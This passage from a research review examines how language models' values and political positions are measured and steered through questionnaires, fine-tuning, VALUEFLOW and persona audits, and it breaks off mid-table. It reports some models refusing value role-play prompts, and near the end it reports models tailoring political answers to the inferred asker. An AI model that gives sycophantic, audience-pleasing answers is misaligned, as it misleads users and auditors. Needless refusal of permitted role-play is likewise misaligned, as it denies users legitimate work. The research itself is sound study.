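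Researchers can avoid the judge by asking the model to fill in a psychologist's questionnaire. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince of Lancaster University gave GPT-4o mini the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 statements and divides Schwartz's ten values into 19 narrower ones. They wrote one persona for each of the ten values and another for its opposite, using three descriptive words per persona. For self-direction, Schwartz's descriptors include freedom, creativity and independence. The model answered the questionnaire 300 times as each of the 20 personas.

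Each persona moved its target value in the intended direction relative to a "neutral individual". Across personas, related values rose and fell together, much as expected from Schwartz's circle. The researchers also compared the results with median scores from 49 cultural groups, after adjusting for how highly each respondent rated values in general. Security was the exception to the expected pattern. The persona that rejected security still scored above the human median on personal security, and the one that embraced it scored below the median on societal security.

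The way the questions were presented also mattered. The study compared five formats using Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether several items seem to measure the same thing. For $m$ items about one value,

$$\text{alpha}=\frac{m}{m-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across runs and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the items' sum. With all 57 statements in one prompt, 16 of the 19 values reached the usual threshold of 0.60. With each statement in a separate prompt, none did. Hyland and colleagues conclude that the model needs surrounding context to reason coherently about values.

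However, separate prompts would produce an alpha near zero even if the model's values were perfectly coherent. The answers in a run are generated separately, so they vary independently, and the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. The higher figures for the single prompt show that its answers depend on one another, but this could be simply because the model keeps its answers consistent with what it has just written.

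The ratings also changed with the format. With the same general prompt, the average rating for the security of society was 1.71 when statements were presented separately, 2.79 when presented together and 4.28 when presented one by one in a conversation. On a six-point scale, those differences are large enough to mistake for the effect of a persona.

Other studies also find that expressed values are unstable. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, tested eight models with six kinds of prompt, including personas, persuasion and scenarios. The larger models' value rankings were much more susceptible to outside influence than the smaller ones'. This makes a model's default values harder to measure, but it helps users who want the model to follow a profile. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that answers vary even when the same question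 is repeated, and so treats a model's values as a distribution.

A persona prompt may help a model answer a single questionnaire consistently. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) found that models given only the questionnaire often contradicted themselves or gave nearly the same answers for different simulated people, and that prompts describing a personality made each profile more consistent. Keeping that profile in other contexts is harder. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) found that some models' values changed more with a change of topic than the values of 10- and 20-year-olds had changed over years of growing up.

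Even a stable questionnaire score might mean little, because the profile and the questions often use similar language. A model told that it values freedom can agree that freedom matters without any change in the advice it gives. The IBM benchmark has the same weakness, since its steering statements and profiling questions come from one pool. Han and colleagues also found that their steering vectors moved questionnaire answers much more than free-form ones. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) say it is uncertain whether the values measured by such tests predict what models do.

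### Survey-to-Behavior: training on ratings and testing judgements

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (earlier known as Survey-to-Behavior), Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's survey answers also changes its behaviour, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B. They wrote 594 descriptions of people's attitudes and actions, each tied to one of Schwartz's values, and recorded how each model rated them from 1 to 6. For each value, they then fine-tuned a separate version of the model on ratings of 1 for that value's descriptions and the model's original ratings for all the others. They trained a control version on the original ratings alone.

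Judged by the questionnaire, the training worked well. Ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.26 to 2.57 points on descriptions held out from training, while ratings for other values changed by 0.18 to 0.56 points.

The behavioural test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone recently out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the poster. GPT-4o labelled the main value in each post and the verdict that each attitude towards that value would favour, and human checkers generally found the labels reasonable.

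The researchers measured "probability gain". Probability that moves to the expected verdict counts as +1, probability on the opposite verdict as −1, and probability on the remaining verdict as 0.5. If 10 percentage points shift from the opposite verdict to the expected one, the gain is 20 per cent, so the effects look about twice as large as they are.

| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
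|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.51 | 25.62 | 8.72 |
| Security | 10.64 | 12.35 | 60.66 |
| Universalism | 3.62 | 8.17 | 14.55 |
| Conformity | −3.58 | −2.39 | −3.04 |
| Average of seven values, by number of posts | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |

Survey training transferred to these judgements better than direct preference optimisation or steering vectors built from the same descriptions, whose average gains ranged from −3.59 to 1.18. But the gains differed widely between values, and Qwen's average would be only about 9.5 without security. For conformity, the models learned to rate the value lower, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction, so testing them with a questionnaire alone would have wrongly suggested that the steering had worked.

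Nie and colleagues suspected that wording explained the conformity results, because about three quarters of the conformity descriptions used terms such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", while most other values were described more actively, in terms of choosing or pursuing something. When GPT-4o rewrote the conformity descriptions in more active language, the gains became positive in all three models, between 2.03 and 3.55. Rewriting the universalism descriptions in terms of restraint had the opposite effect, and Qwen's gain fell from 14.55 to −11.76. They instructed GPT-4o to preserve each value's meaning, but rewrites that changed the results this much may also have changed which part of the value the models learned.

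Raising values worked less well than lowering them. The average shift in the intended direction was 3.61 for raising and 10.54 for lowering in Llama, and 2.11 and 18.33 in Qwen. Falcon hardly moved. Baseline ratings were already high for most values, so the models again had less room to move up.

In the Reddit test, a model still picks a verdict from a short list, so the researchers also tried MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which a model makes a series of choices. Lowering the value placed on achievement reduced all three models' game scores, by 3.08 to 9.55, which makes sense because the games reward points and completed goals. Lowering the value placed on power had mixed effects. Llama's total on the games' measure of power rose by 5.45 after it was trained to rate power as unimportant. The survey descriptions of power mostly concern legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, whereas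 the games record power-seeking and harm, so the two may measure quite different things even though both are called power.

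## VALUEFLOW: asking for a value at a stated strength

VALUEFLOW, which Kim and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, uses language models to measure things that formulas like those of Chang and colleagues can't, such as how strongly a piece of advice supports tradition. Kim and colleagues then used it to test whether models can express a value at a requested strength.

They call the goal steerability with intensity. A user sends a request $x$ with a list of pairs $(a_i,\lambda_i)$, each giving a value and the strength she wants. The model succeeds if its answer $y$ satisfies

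$$I(y\mid x,a_i)\approx\lambda_i\quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $I$ measures how strongly the answer supports or opposes a value. Suppose the shopkeeper's daughter asks for tradition at 6 and self-direction at 3, on a scale from −10 to 10. An answer that scores 9 and 3 misses the target, although the IBM benchmark's indices would reward it for going further. The definition doesn't say how close is close enough, and it is only as good as the measure $I$.

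### Why rank answers instead of rating them

The simplest way to get $I$ is to ask a language model for a number. In their conference talk, Kim and colleagues gave five models the text "Stealing bread for my father who is going to starve" and asked how strongly it supported benevolence. The ratings were −10, −8, 0, 7 and 10. Perhaps some models rated the theft and others the motive. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that ratings also shifted after small changes to the judge's prompt, such as listing a scoring rubric in a different order.

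Kim and colleagues argue that models agree more when they judge which of two texts supports a value more strongly. For each of 32 values, they collected 10,000 short texts from existing datasets, with roughly equal numbers for and against the value. They paired each text with 30 others chosen at random and had five open models pick the more supportive text in each pair.

The Plackett-Luce model turns such choices into scores. It gives each text $i$ a hidden strength $\theta_i$ and treats a ranking $\pi$ of $k$ texts as a series of picks, first the top text from all $k$, then the next from those that remain:

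$$P(\pi)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_j}}}{\sum_{l=j}^{k}e^{\theta_{\pi_l}}}.$$

If three texts have strengths of 2, 1 and 0, the strongest comes first with probability 0.67 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the full order has a probability of 0.49. Fitting looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. If judges split evenly over two texts, the texts get similar strengths, so inconsistent choices still help estimate the strengths.

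The researchers then subtract the average strength for that value and rescale the results so that the most extreme text scores 10 or −10. A person reviews any score that at least two of seven models flag as implausible.

After this rescaling, zero is the average score of the texts collected for a value, so it is neutral only if supporting and opposing texts balance. Each value is rescaled separately, so a 6 on tradition and a 6 on self-direction are not necessarily equally strong.

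To score a new answer, a judge model ranks it three times, each time among five of these texts, called anchors, drawn from different parts of the scale. The anchors' known scores stay fixed, and the fitting estimates only the answer's score. Suppose the anchors are at −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 each time. If the judge always places the answer between 4 and 8, the estimated score is 6.0. If one ranking instead places it above 8, the estimate rises to 7.4. A final calibration step follows, and the score can't exceed that of the strongest anchor the judge saw.

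### How much more stable the rankings are

Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values.

| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance of a text's scores across judge models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between its highest and lowest scores | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts that some judges score as supporting and others as opposing | 48% | 29% |
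| Average change when the judge's prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Pairs in the same order as the human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Some of the large fall in variance may come from the scale. Halving every score would cut the variance to a quarter without making the judges agree more, and rescaling by the most extreme text could pull ordinary texts toward the middle. The disagreements over sign and the comparisons with human labels are better evidence, and they show a smaller improvement. Even with ranking, judges disagree about whether a text supports or opposes the value in 29 per cent of cases.

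Research on other uses of model judges is mixed. For academic reviewing, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the advantage of comparison came from where the scores fell on the scale and disappeared after recalibration. That can't fully explain the VALUEFLOW results, because ranking also improved the order of the texts, which recalibrating ratings would not change. One likely reason is that ratings are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs. Asking it directly which answer was better recovered some of the lost distinctions.

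Comparisons have a weakness too, because they can force a choice between nearly equal texts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges often reversed their verdicts on answers they had scored almost equally. For the anchors, 30 comparisons per text should average out much of this noise. A new answer gets only three rankings, but widely spaced anchors make close calls rarer. Kim and colleagues found that scores from three rankings came within one point of those from a much longer run.

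### Ten models and four requested strengths

The main experiment used 500 requests from five datasets, which included moral dilemmas and survey questions. The 32 values came from four theories: Schwartz's ten values plus humility and face (protecting one's public image), six moral foundations such as care and loyalty, the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven duties, and seven groups of human rights.

Each prompt set one of four strengths. One kind of prompt described a person who strongly values something (+2), slightly values it (+1), slightly rejects it (−1) or strongly rejects it (−2). Another kind did not name the value but showed three texts from the matching part of the scale that the user had supposedly written or agreed with. Gemma 3 27B judged answers of up to 100 words.

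Kim and colleagues sort the ten models into four groups. All were released between December 2024 and August 2025, so the grouping is weak evidence about the assistants people use in late 2026.

| Steerability | Models and release dates | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Phi-4 (December 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Hardly moved on values such as benevolence, even at −2 |
| Weak | Qwen3 32B (April 2025), gpt-oss 20B (August 2025) | Followed positive requests, but negative ones only slightly |
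| Moderate | Mistral Small 3.1 (March 2025), GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Moved in both directions, by amounts that varied with the value |
| Strong | Gemma 3 27B (March 2025), GLM-4 32B (April 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025), Grok 4 (July 2025) | Moved furthest, including sharp falls on benevolence and universalism |

Showing the models a user's texts produced the same order but smaller extremes.

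Two models can fail to shift their answers to match a requested value strength for different reasons. In one case, the prompt described someone who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, and the request offered a choice between a large donation to charity and a luxury the person had been saving for. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to play the role. Phi-4 accepted it but suggested splitting the money between the two, which such a person would be unlikely to do.

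The refusal rates fit these examples. Refusals became more common as targets became more negative, and Claude refused far more often than Phi-4 on benevolence and universalism. If the judge scored refusals like other answers, some of them would also have counted as support for the value. For example, Claude's objection that the role "could normalize harmful attitudes toward loved ones" is itself fairly benevolent.

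The main results don't directly test the definition of steerability with intensity. They report the shift

$$\Delta=s_{\text{steered}}-s_{\text{default}},$$

which measures how far an answer moved, whereas the definition concerns how close it came to the target. When the researchers chose user texts for the second kind of prompt, they treated scores from 3 to 7 as +1 and from 7 to 10 as +2. They could have reported how often the answers landed in those bands. They do acknowledge that exact control is not always achieved, especially for negative requests and combinations of values.

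### Headroom and resistance

Kim and colleagues found three patterns across values. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism and most of the rights rose when requested but were hard to lower. Many of Schwartz's values and the duties moved both ways, though security, which the models supported strongly by default, mostly moved down.

As with the IBM benchmark, dividing each shift by the largest shift possible distinguishes resistance from a starting score that left little room to move. The scores in this table are invented.

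| Case | Default | Answer at +2 | Answer at −2 | Share of room used upward | Share of room used downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little headroom | 7 | 8.5 | −1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Resistance to negative requests | 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 50% | 10% |
| Resistance in both directions | 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 10% | 10% |

Security probably resembles the first case, as Kim and colleagues suggest. Phi-4 and Claude barely shift on benevolence, which looks like genuine resistance because a helpful assistant has plenty of room to become less benevolent. The same distinction matters when a model moves further toward one political side than the other.

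The scoring method can also lower the maximum possible score, because an answer can't score above the strongest anchor shown to the judge. Two answers of quite different strength may therefore both get 8.

Four of the ten models made large downward moves on benevolence and universalism, so Kim and colleagues' summary of the results in their talk, "Models steer up easily, down rarely", is too strong. It also doesn't apply to every kind of test, since the models in the IBM benchmark started high and moved further down than up.

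Resistance to steering can depend on how the prompt describes the value. In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues compared steering a value directly with steering its components. When they asked models to reject conformity, the answers still supported it, with an average score of 4.7. When they asked models to reject its two components, following rules and avoiding upsetting others, the average fell to −1.7. Positive requests scored about the same either way, at 7.1 and 7.5. The models could apparently oppose conformity, but asking them directly didn't get them to do it. Nie and colleagues also found that rewording their descriptions of conformity changed the outcome of training, so conformity may be easier to change than its flat results suggest.

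The researchers also tried steering Qwen3 32B with steering vectors and with a small trained module that fed values into the model. Neither gave much control, but Qwen3 was also one of the models that responded more weakly to prompts. *Persona Dosing* (2026) calibrates an activation-based method by measuring how strongly a model expresses a trait at each strength setting. The resulting curve shows which setting to use for a requested score.

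### Two and five values at once

A real profile usually contains several values. Kim and colleagues first tested pairs of values at strengths of (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, −2). The effects of similar values roughly added up, so changing (2, 1) to (1, 2) shifted the balance as expected. With opposed values, models tended to favour one over the other. When asked to strongly reject both, they often lowered one sharply while the other fell only a little or even rose.

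Asking for one answer that rejects two opposed values is odd. Advice usually dismisses tradition by praising independence, so lowering one value tends to raise the other. But an answer could still reject both by telling the shopkeeper's daughter to let the bank's adviser decide whether to sell the shop, which respects neither her independence nor her family's customs.

The researchers gave five values targets of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, and rotated the targets among the values. The value with +2 largely determined the result. Negative targets mostly weakened a value without turning the answer against it. When universalism had +2 and benevolence −2, benevolence moved only toward neutral. Conformity sometimes fell under a strong request for universalism, even though the target for conformity was positive.

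The choice between charity and luxury shows why one value dominates. One profile strongly valued pleasure, slightly valued achievement and power, slightly rejected independence and strongly rejected excitement. All six models whose answers the paper prints kept the luxury. That is the right choice for someone who puts pleasure first, and with only two options, the lesser values can appear only in the reasons. Gemma 3's answer, for example, mentioned hoping for some recognition of its good taste, which reflects achievement at least slightly. So steering has not always failed when the top value dominates. A fairer test would include requests where the top value is irrelevant and the answer depends on the others.

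The weak negative targets are harder to excuse, since they are part of the profile too. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*, criticise methods that treat several values as independent and equally important. Profiles with different strengths avoid treating values as equally important, but the results for opposed pairs suggest that values are still treated as independent.

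### Profiles of demographic groups

VALUEFLOW can also build a profile from survey data. For 22 demographic groups in OpinionQA, Kim and colleagues used 5 per cent of the data to estimate how strongly each group's answers expressed each value. For example, if 60 per cent of a group choose an answer that scores 5 on security and 40 per cent choose one that scores −3, the expected score is $0.6\times5-0.4\times3=1.8$. The method multiplies this by a score for how relevant the answers are to security, which comes from a small model trained to place texts near the values they express. With a relevance of 0.5, the question contributes 0.9. Averaging these contributions over questions and rescaling gives the group's profile.

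The researchers put the profile in the prompt and had models predict each group's most common answer to other questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight attributes, such as region, race and religion.

| Model | Prompt names the group | Profile of Schwartz's values | Profile of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 56.5% | 58.6% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 53.2% | 57.8% | 56.3% |
| GLM-4 32B | 57.5% | 58.2% | 59.4% |

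Most of Phi-4's gain came from race and religion, two attributes on which it started poorly. With the profile of Schwartz's values, its accuracy rose from 42.9 to 55.7 per cent on race and from 44.5 to 58.9 per cent on religion, while the other six attributes gained about 1.5 points on average. Kim and colleagues claim on their project page an improvement on every attribute, but in the paper's results, simply naming the group beat both profiles in five of 24 combinations of model and attribute.

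The comparison also favours the profiles, because they contain information from the group's own survey answers and the simple prompt doesn't. Putting some of those answers directly into the prompt would be a better baseline, because raw answers worked well in Sorensen and colleagues' study of individuals. Predicting only the most common answer ignores disagreement within a group, which was Santurkar and colleagues' main concern.

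### Human checks and what one number leaves out

Twenty-five people checked VALUEFLOW's scores. They gave 2,000 ratings and made 1,500 further judgements, choosing between pairs of texts or sorting texts into six bands. Kim and colleagues report that VALUEFLOW's scores differed from the human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 for four models that rated the texts directly. People agreed with VALUEFLOW's choice in 85.3 per cent of pairs. The two texts' scores differed by 6.44 points on average in those pairs and by 2.80 in the pairs where people disagreed, so disagreements tended to involve texts of similar strength. People put 60.8 per cent of texts in the same band as VALUEFLOW did, and 86.7 per cent within one band of it.

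These are good results, but the combined choices of five models were compared with individual models' ratings. Averaging several models' ratings would have been a tougher baseline. The examples shown to the raters were short texts, much like the anchors, so the study is better evidence for the anchors' scores than for the scores of 100-word steered answers.

Gemma 3 was the judge, one of the models that scored the anchors, and one of the four most steerable models. It may recognise a value more easily in text that resembles its own writing. Kim and colleagues chose it because it showed the least preference for whichever text came first, and they report only modest differences when other models judged. That is reassuring, although models trained on similar data could make the same mistakes in recognising tradition.

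Even a perfect judge would lose information by reducing an answer to one number per value. When Qwen3 played the person who rejects the well-being of loved ones, it gave the money to charity, apparently because that would hurt its family. The choice looks generous but the motive is spiteful, so no single score describes both. The advice to the shopkeeper's daughter has the same problem. An answer that praises three generations of work at length and then tells her to take the job could score 5 on tradition, and so could one that recommends a trial year in the shop in a single dry sentence.

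Separate scores also don't show which value takes priority in a conflict. An answer can express equal support for tradition and self-direction even when its recommendation favours one of them. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) measures the priority between two values directly, as a margin in favour of one over the other. In one of its experiments, steering shifted all ten value pairs toward the preferred value, but by very different amounts.

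## Steering seven commercial models across the political spectrum

Most models lean left on political questionnaires, which gives them more room to move right than left. If a study measures only how far a model moves, a large shift can therefore reflect the distance to the target rather than how easily the model is steered. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with seven commercial models in May 2026: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Several were smaller or older than their developers' best models at the time.

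Each model responded to 70 statements from a public political quiz with one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The quiz converts these answers into scores from 0 to 100 on four axes. From 0 to 100, the economic axis runs from the free market to the left, the society axis from tradition to progress, the government axis from authority to liberty, and the diplomatic axis from nation to world.

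The researchers steered each model by replacing its system prompt with a second-person persona of 70 to 250 words. The twelve personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three intensities. The hardline authoritarian, for example, believes in "control as salvation". The researchers also included an unsteered baseline and ran every condition ten times, which produced 63,700 answers.

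### Why the persona explains nearly everything

The persona explained 88 per cent of the variance in economic scores and 93 per cent in society scores, while the model explained 2.5 and 0.7 per cent, respectively.

These shares depend heavily on which personas the researchers chose. Suppose two models always differ by 10 points, and two extreme personas produce average scores of 10 and 90. The variance between personas is $40^2=1600$ and the variance between models is $5^2=25$, so the persona explains 98 per cent of the total. If milder personas produced averages of 45 and 55, the persona would explain only half for the same models.

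Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the high share of variance explained by personas is partly a result of the design. They argue that the low share for models is not, because a model that did not move would have raised it. But a model that moves only between 45 and 55 has the same average as one that moves between 10 and 90, so the share for models can be zero even when one model is far more steerable than the other. Such differences appear in the interaction between persona and model, which explained another 8 per cent of the variance on the economic axis and 5 per cent on the society axis. Across the twelve personas, the average distance from baseline ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi K2, though the margins of error overlap widely.

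Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) audited 26 models and found the reverse, with model identity explaining more than 90 per cent of the variance. They kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. The two results are compatible, because unsteered models can differ consistently from one another, but much less than a revolutionary socialist differs from a free-marketeer.

### Distance moved and distance left

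Bućan and colleagues report both displacement from the baseline and proximity to the target. Suppose a model starts at 70 on the economic axis:

| Request | Answer | Displacement | Distance left to target | Share of available distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left, toward 100 | 95 | 25 | 5 | 83% |
| Move right, toward 0 | 15 | 55 | 15 | 79% |

The right looks more than twice as easy to reach as the left when measured by displacement, but the left looks easier when measured by proximity. The last column adjusts for the unequal room to move in each direction and shows little difference between left and right.

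These are the averages for the most extreme personas in the audit. Displacement here combines movement on the economic and society axes, while the remaining distance is measured to the end of one axis.

| Persona | Displacement | Distance left to target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

The two measures conflict on the economic axis, as in the invented example. Bućan and colleagues attribute this to the models' starting positions, since six of the seven start on the left. From a starting point of 60, both economic personas would cover about 80 per cent of the available distance. These results therefore give little reason to think that models comply more readily with right-wing economic prompts.

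However, the authoritarian persona leads on both measures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the libertarian persona because the table measures its distance to the progressive end of the society axis, while its main subject is the power of government. But the authoritarian persona also leads on the government axis, where the models started at an average of about 56, close to the middle. It moved them to about 6, which is 89 per cent of the available distance in that direction. The libertarian persona moved them to about 85, which is 67 per cent of the distance in the other direction.

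Bućan and colleagues describe this asymmetry as one of magnitude, not compliance, because every model moved in the requested direction. The models' starting point was too near the middle to account for most of the gap. The study used only one wording for each persona, so the authoritarian persona may simply have been more extreme.

### Earlier reports of asymmetry

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues gave seven open models 200,000 synthetic personas and the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. They then added explicit political labels to the personas. The label "right-authoritarian" moved every model as intended, and in most comparisons it had a larger effect than "left-libertarian". In an earlier paper, *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2024), the same group reported that the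 right-authoritarian label moved Llama by 2.5 standard deviations and Qwen by 2.4 on the libertarian–authoritarian axis.

These figures measure how far the personas moved, and most started in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, where they had less room to move further in that direction. That alone could produce much of the difference. It can't explain why the left-libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics. Perhaps these models responded to the word "libertarian", which Americans associate with free markets. All the models with at least 70 billion parameters moved left, as intended.

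Other researchers reported that models were easier to steer to the left. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked seven models to write statements as a persona that combined a demographic group with an opinion. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported that opinion or its opposite. Models trained with human feedback were especially easy to steer toward opinions associated with liberals and with women. The score is the share of statements on the requested side, which is closer to measuring proximity to the target than displacement from the model's default, so a model that already leans left has an advantage on left-wing opinions. That advantage can't be the whole explanation, because the side a model took on a multiple-choice question matched the side it was easier to steer toward only 51.5 per cent of the time, about as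 often as chance.

Liu and colleagues' main finding is about "incongruous" personas, which hold an opinion that is less common in their demographic group, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending.

| Topic | Statements on the requested side, usual combination | Unusual combination |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Differences in starting point can't easily explain this gap. Each opinion appeared with both groups in a pair, so the model had to argue for the same position as a liberal and as a conservative. When it failed, it sometimes gave the view stereotypically held by the group instead. Such combinations of group and opinion are not rare among people. In the survey the researchers used, 44.5 per cent of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated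 with the other side.

The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now obsolete. The problem seems to have outlasted them.

### Political positions that rarely go together

In a follow-up test, Bućan and colleagues used personas to request a position on two axes at once, such as left-wing economics with traditional social values. On average, each of the seven models ended up 5.8 to 12.9 points closer to the two familiar corners (left and progressive, right and traditional) than to the two mixed ones.

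The models' starting positions could also explain part of this preference for the familiar corners. A model that starts at 70 on both axes and never moves is, on average, about 5.5 points closer to the familiar pair than to the other pair. Grok provides a better test because it started at 46 on the economic axis and 59 on the society axis, which is almost equally far from both pairs. It still ended up 11.2 points closer to the familiar pair, so the preference seems real at least for Grok. When the personas combined economics with views on government power, the other six models showed this preference but Grok did not.

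The personas that combined economics and government never mentioned tradition or progress, but the authoritarian right-wing persona still moved every model from the progressive half of the society axis to the traditional half. This shift would count as a large side effect under Chang and colleagues' measure. Some of the shift may come from the quiz, because a single statement can count toward several axes.

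The combined requests also separated the models more clearly than the single requests had. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed fairly close to their starting positions, and each model's four answers enclosed only 11 to 13 per cent of the economic–society plane, compared with 23 to 33 per cent for the other four models.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reported a similar difficulty in open models and tested whether it depended on model size. They gave the Political Compass Test to four Gemma 3 and four Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each persona, they sampled 300 prompt variations that differed in language, wording, answer format and other details. The table shows how often the largest model in each family chose an answer that leaned toward the requested position. Guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time.

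| Persona | Gemma 3 27B: economic / social | Qwen 3 32B: economic / social |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 84% / 94% | 79% / 89% |
| Libertarian right | 85% / 70% | 76% / 68% |
| Authoritarian left | 89% / 53% | 83% / 46% |
| Authoritarian right | 77% / 81% | 67% / 75% |

The authoritarian left is the clear exception. For this persona, the models' economic answers moved left as requested, but their social answers were close to chance. They could give authoritarian answers for a right-wing persona, so they do not avoid such answers in general.

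Refusals don't explain the failure either, since a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04 per cent of the relevant explanations. In one case, the largest Gemma model, playing the authoritarian leftist, rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. That is a reasonable answer for an authoritarian socialist, but the test scores it as libertarian. Debevc and colleagues could not determine whether the test, the training data or safety training was responsible.

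Larger models separated the personas more clearly. The smallest Gemma model scored 50 per cent for every persona on both axes, so its position near the centre of the compass reflects uninformative answers rather than moderation. The 12-billion-parameter version started at −2.7 on an economic axis from −10 (left) to 10 (right). A free-market persona moved it to 6.9 and a Marxist one to −7.4. The free-market shift was about twice as large, but the Marxist persona brought the model slightly closer to its end of the axis, much as happened with the commercial models.

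With only four sizes per family, the trend is suggestive at best. It fits the results of Bernardelle and colleagues, whose smaller models were also the ones that moved the wrong way. Longer persona descriptions helped only the larger models, so a more detailed profile may not help a very small model much.

### When stronger prompts stop working

In the commercial audit, a more extreme persona did not always produce more extreme answers. Five of the seven models scored as less left-wing on the economic axis with the revolutionary leftist persona than with the next milder left-wing one. On the measure that combines both axes, three of the seven moved less with the revolutionary persona.

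Bućan and colleagues see this as evidence against pure sycophancy, since a model that only mirrored its instructions should keep moving as the instructions get stronger. They suggest that safety training or a limit on what the model has learned might hold it back, but acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. A simpler possibility is that the model plays its role well. A revolutionary who regards all private wealth as theft might reject a proposal to tax the rich because it leaves them their property, and the quiz would then record a move to the right.

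The models chose the neutral option 38 per cent of the time at baseline but only 2 per cent of the time as the revolutionary leftist. With the most extreme authoritarian and libertarian personas, the rate fell below 1 per cent.

Refusals were also rare, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the main results. Because the main test required a label for every statement, the researchers ran a small check on DeepSeek with a prompt that explicitly permitted refusal, and it refused 5 of 420 times. They didn't run this check on the other six models, and DeepSeek had moved the least, so the result is little evidence about the others. In the follow-up tests, the few refusals came from Claude without a persona, and none came from a steered model. Playing a role may make a model more willing to answer, because the opinion no longer appears to be its own.

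### Human rights in English, Romanian and Chinese

A forced label can also hide resistance that a written answer would make obvious. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to respond in their own words to scenarios in which a government restricts a right. In one scenario, people in a hurricane shelter must wear electronic wristbands that track their movements. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

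The system prompt described the model as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average gap between the two personas was 3.10 points out of a possible 4, larger than in Romanian or Chinese. Samway and colleagues suggest that models may respond more to English personas because English dominates their training.

This measure compares two opposite personas, so it doesn't depend on the model's default position, but it can't show which direction is easier to steer toward. Gemma 3 27B moved the most. Its average was 2.27 by default and close to the maximum of 5 as a defender of government authority. Because the scale starts at 1, at most 1.27 points of its total gap can have come from moving toward individual rights.

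Claude Sonnet 4 moved the least. Even in the role of a defender of government authority, it averaged 2.4, still on the side of rejecting the restrictions. Its gap was smaller in English than in the other two languages, the reverse of the general pattern. The researchers suggest that Claude's safety training may carry over imperfectly from English. If so, a developer who tests a model's limits only in English may overestimate how well those limits hold in other languages.

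In the political audit, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved to the authoritarian side along with every other model. The two versions may differ, but the tasks also differ, since choosing "agree" in character commits a model to less than writing a defence of tracking wristbands. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that forcing models to choose a label may exaggerate steerability by leaving no room for hesitation or mixed views.

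### The person a model thinks is asking

Measuring displacement requires a baseline, and a model's baseline can depend on what the prompt suggests about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models, without a system prompt, 500 American survey questions on which the parties differ most. They varied only a sentence in which the user introduced herself, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear.

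| User | Model's answer closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' | Model thinks the user wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% | 75% |
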